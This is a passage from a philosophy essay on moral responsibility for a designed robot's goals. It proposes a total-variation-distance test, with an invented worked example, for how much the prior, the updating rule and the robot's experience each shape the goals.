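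Still, some interventions on children seem to matter even at an early age. Mele imagines Mickey, a kind little boy who has only just become old enough to be responsible for anything. Manipulators replace his values with a rascal's overnight, and the next morning he is nasty to a playmate. Mele thinks it would be unfair to blame him, partly because he had played a small part in forming his old values, and partly because he would probably not have been nasty without the manipulators. McKenna disagrees and thinks that a child's first values are a matter of luck however the child gets them. Mele's second reason depends on what would have happened without the manipulation, and an experimenter can find that out for a robot.

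### A sensitivity test

The test is to change one design choice, keep everything else the same, and measure how far the distribution of goals moves. A suitable measure is the *total variation distance* between two distributions *P* and *Q*:

TV(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ_g |*P*(*g*) − *Q*(*g*)|

The total variation distance between two priors *P* and *Q* is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no goals in common. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that *P* and *Q* give to any set of goals. Suppose one prior gives a robot's three goals probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, and another gives them 40%, 40% and 20%. The differences are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the distance is half their sum, or 0.3. Someone who sees a single goal and guesses which of the two equally likely priors produced it can be right at most 65% of the time, which is (1 + 0.3)/2.

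The same measure can compare the influence of the prior, the updating rule and the robot's experience. The baseline below is the robot that started at 70%, 20% and 10% and learned to throw under the rule that favours improvement, and each row changes one thing about it. In the last row, the ball rolls out of reach early on, so the robot learns nothing from trying to land it. The rule then divides both landing weights by 8 and leaves the weight on spot 3 unchanged.

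| What changes | Spot 3 | One landing | Two landings | Distance from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 13% | 29% | 58% | 0 |
| The prior, to 40%, 40% and 20% | 4% | 32% | 64% | 0.09 |
| The updating rule, to one that favours reliable goals | 93% | 7% | under 1% | 0.80 |
| The robot's experience | 95% | 3% | 2% | 0.82 |

In this invented example, experience cuts the effect of the prior from 0.3 to 0.09, as the middle position predicts. But the designer's updating rule matters almost as much as everything that happened to the robot, which is consistent with the objection to that position. Only an experiment could show which pattern is typical of real agents.

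The table uses the same experience for the robot under both priors. In a real experiment, changing the prior would also change the robot's experience, because a robot that rarely draws ball games gets little practice at them. To measure the prior's full effect, an experimenter should let each robot gather its own experience and compare the goals at the end. Replaying one robot's recorded experience to another measures only the direct effect.

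She also needs to know how much two samples would differ by chance. Two samples of 100 goals from the same distribution over these three goals differ by about 0.07 on average, so a measured distance of 0.09 would mean little with samples of that size. The problem is worse with goal programs, because if every sampled program is unique, any two samples are at distance 1, even if they came from the same sampler. She therefore has to group the programs into kinds, which can reduce the distance but never increase it. Two robots that invent entirely different ball games are at distance 1 if each game counts separately and at distance 0 if they all count as "ball games".

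The same problem arises in philosophy, where De Marco and Cyr mention a mob boss who orders a murder and a hitman who decides how and when to carry it out. The boss's decision more reliably predicts whether the murder happens, and the hitman's more reliably predicts its details. Similarly, a designer might determine that the robot plays with balls, while the robot's history determines which games it plays. Reporting the distance at several levels of detail would show this division.

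Researchers have run informal versions of the test. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, for example, an agent's self-chosen tasks were most varied when the researchers encouraged it to record each task along with its action and the outcome. The paper gives no distributions, so the size of the effect is unknown. Comparisons between language models usually changed several things at once.

A small distance would count against the relocation argument for that system. If a designer tried twenty reasonable priors and the robot had nearly the same goals after a year each time, her choice of prior would hardly have mattered. The comparison has to be limited to reasonable priors because, for any given goal, some universal prior puts almost all its weight on that goal, and including it could push the distance close to 1. Even a small distance would not show that the goals came from the agent, since the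 room or a shared language model might have determined them.

A large distance would be harder to interpret. Ernie's life would have gone very differently if Diana had built another zygote, but Bernie's would also have gone differently if his parents had conceived another one. A different upbringing would probably change a child's goals a lot too, so high sensitivity does not show that an agent's goals belong to someone else.

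The test also can't detect a designer's intentions. Two designers might install the same prior, one because it was the default and the other to get a willing servant. The distance between their robots' goals would be zero, but an objection like Bales's might apply to only one of the two cases.
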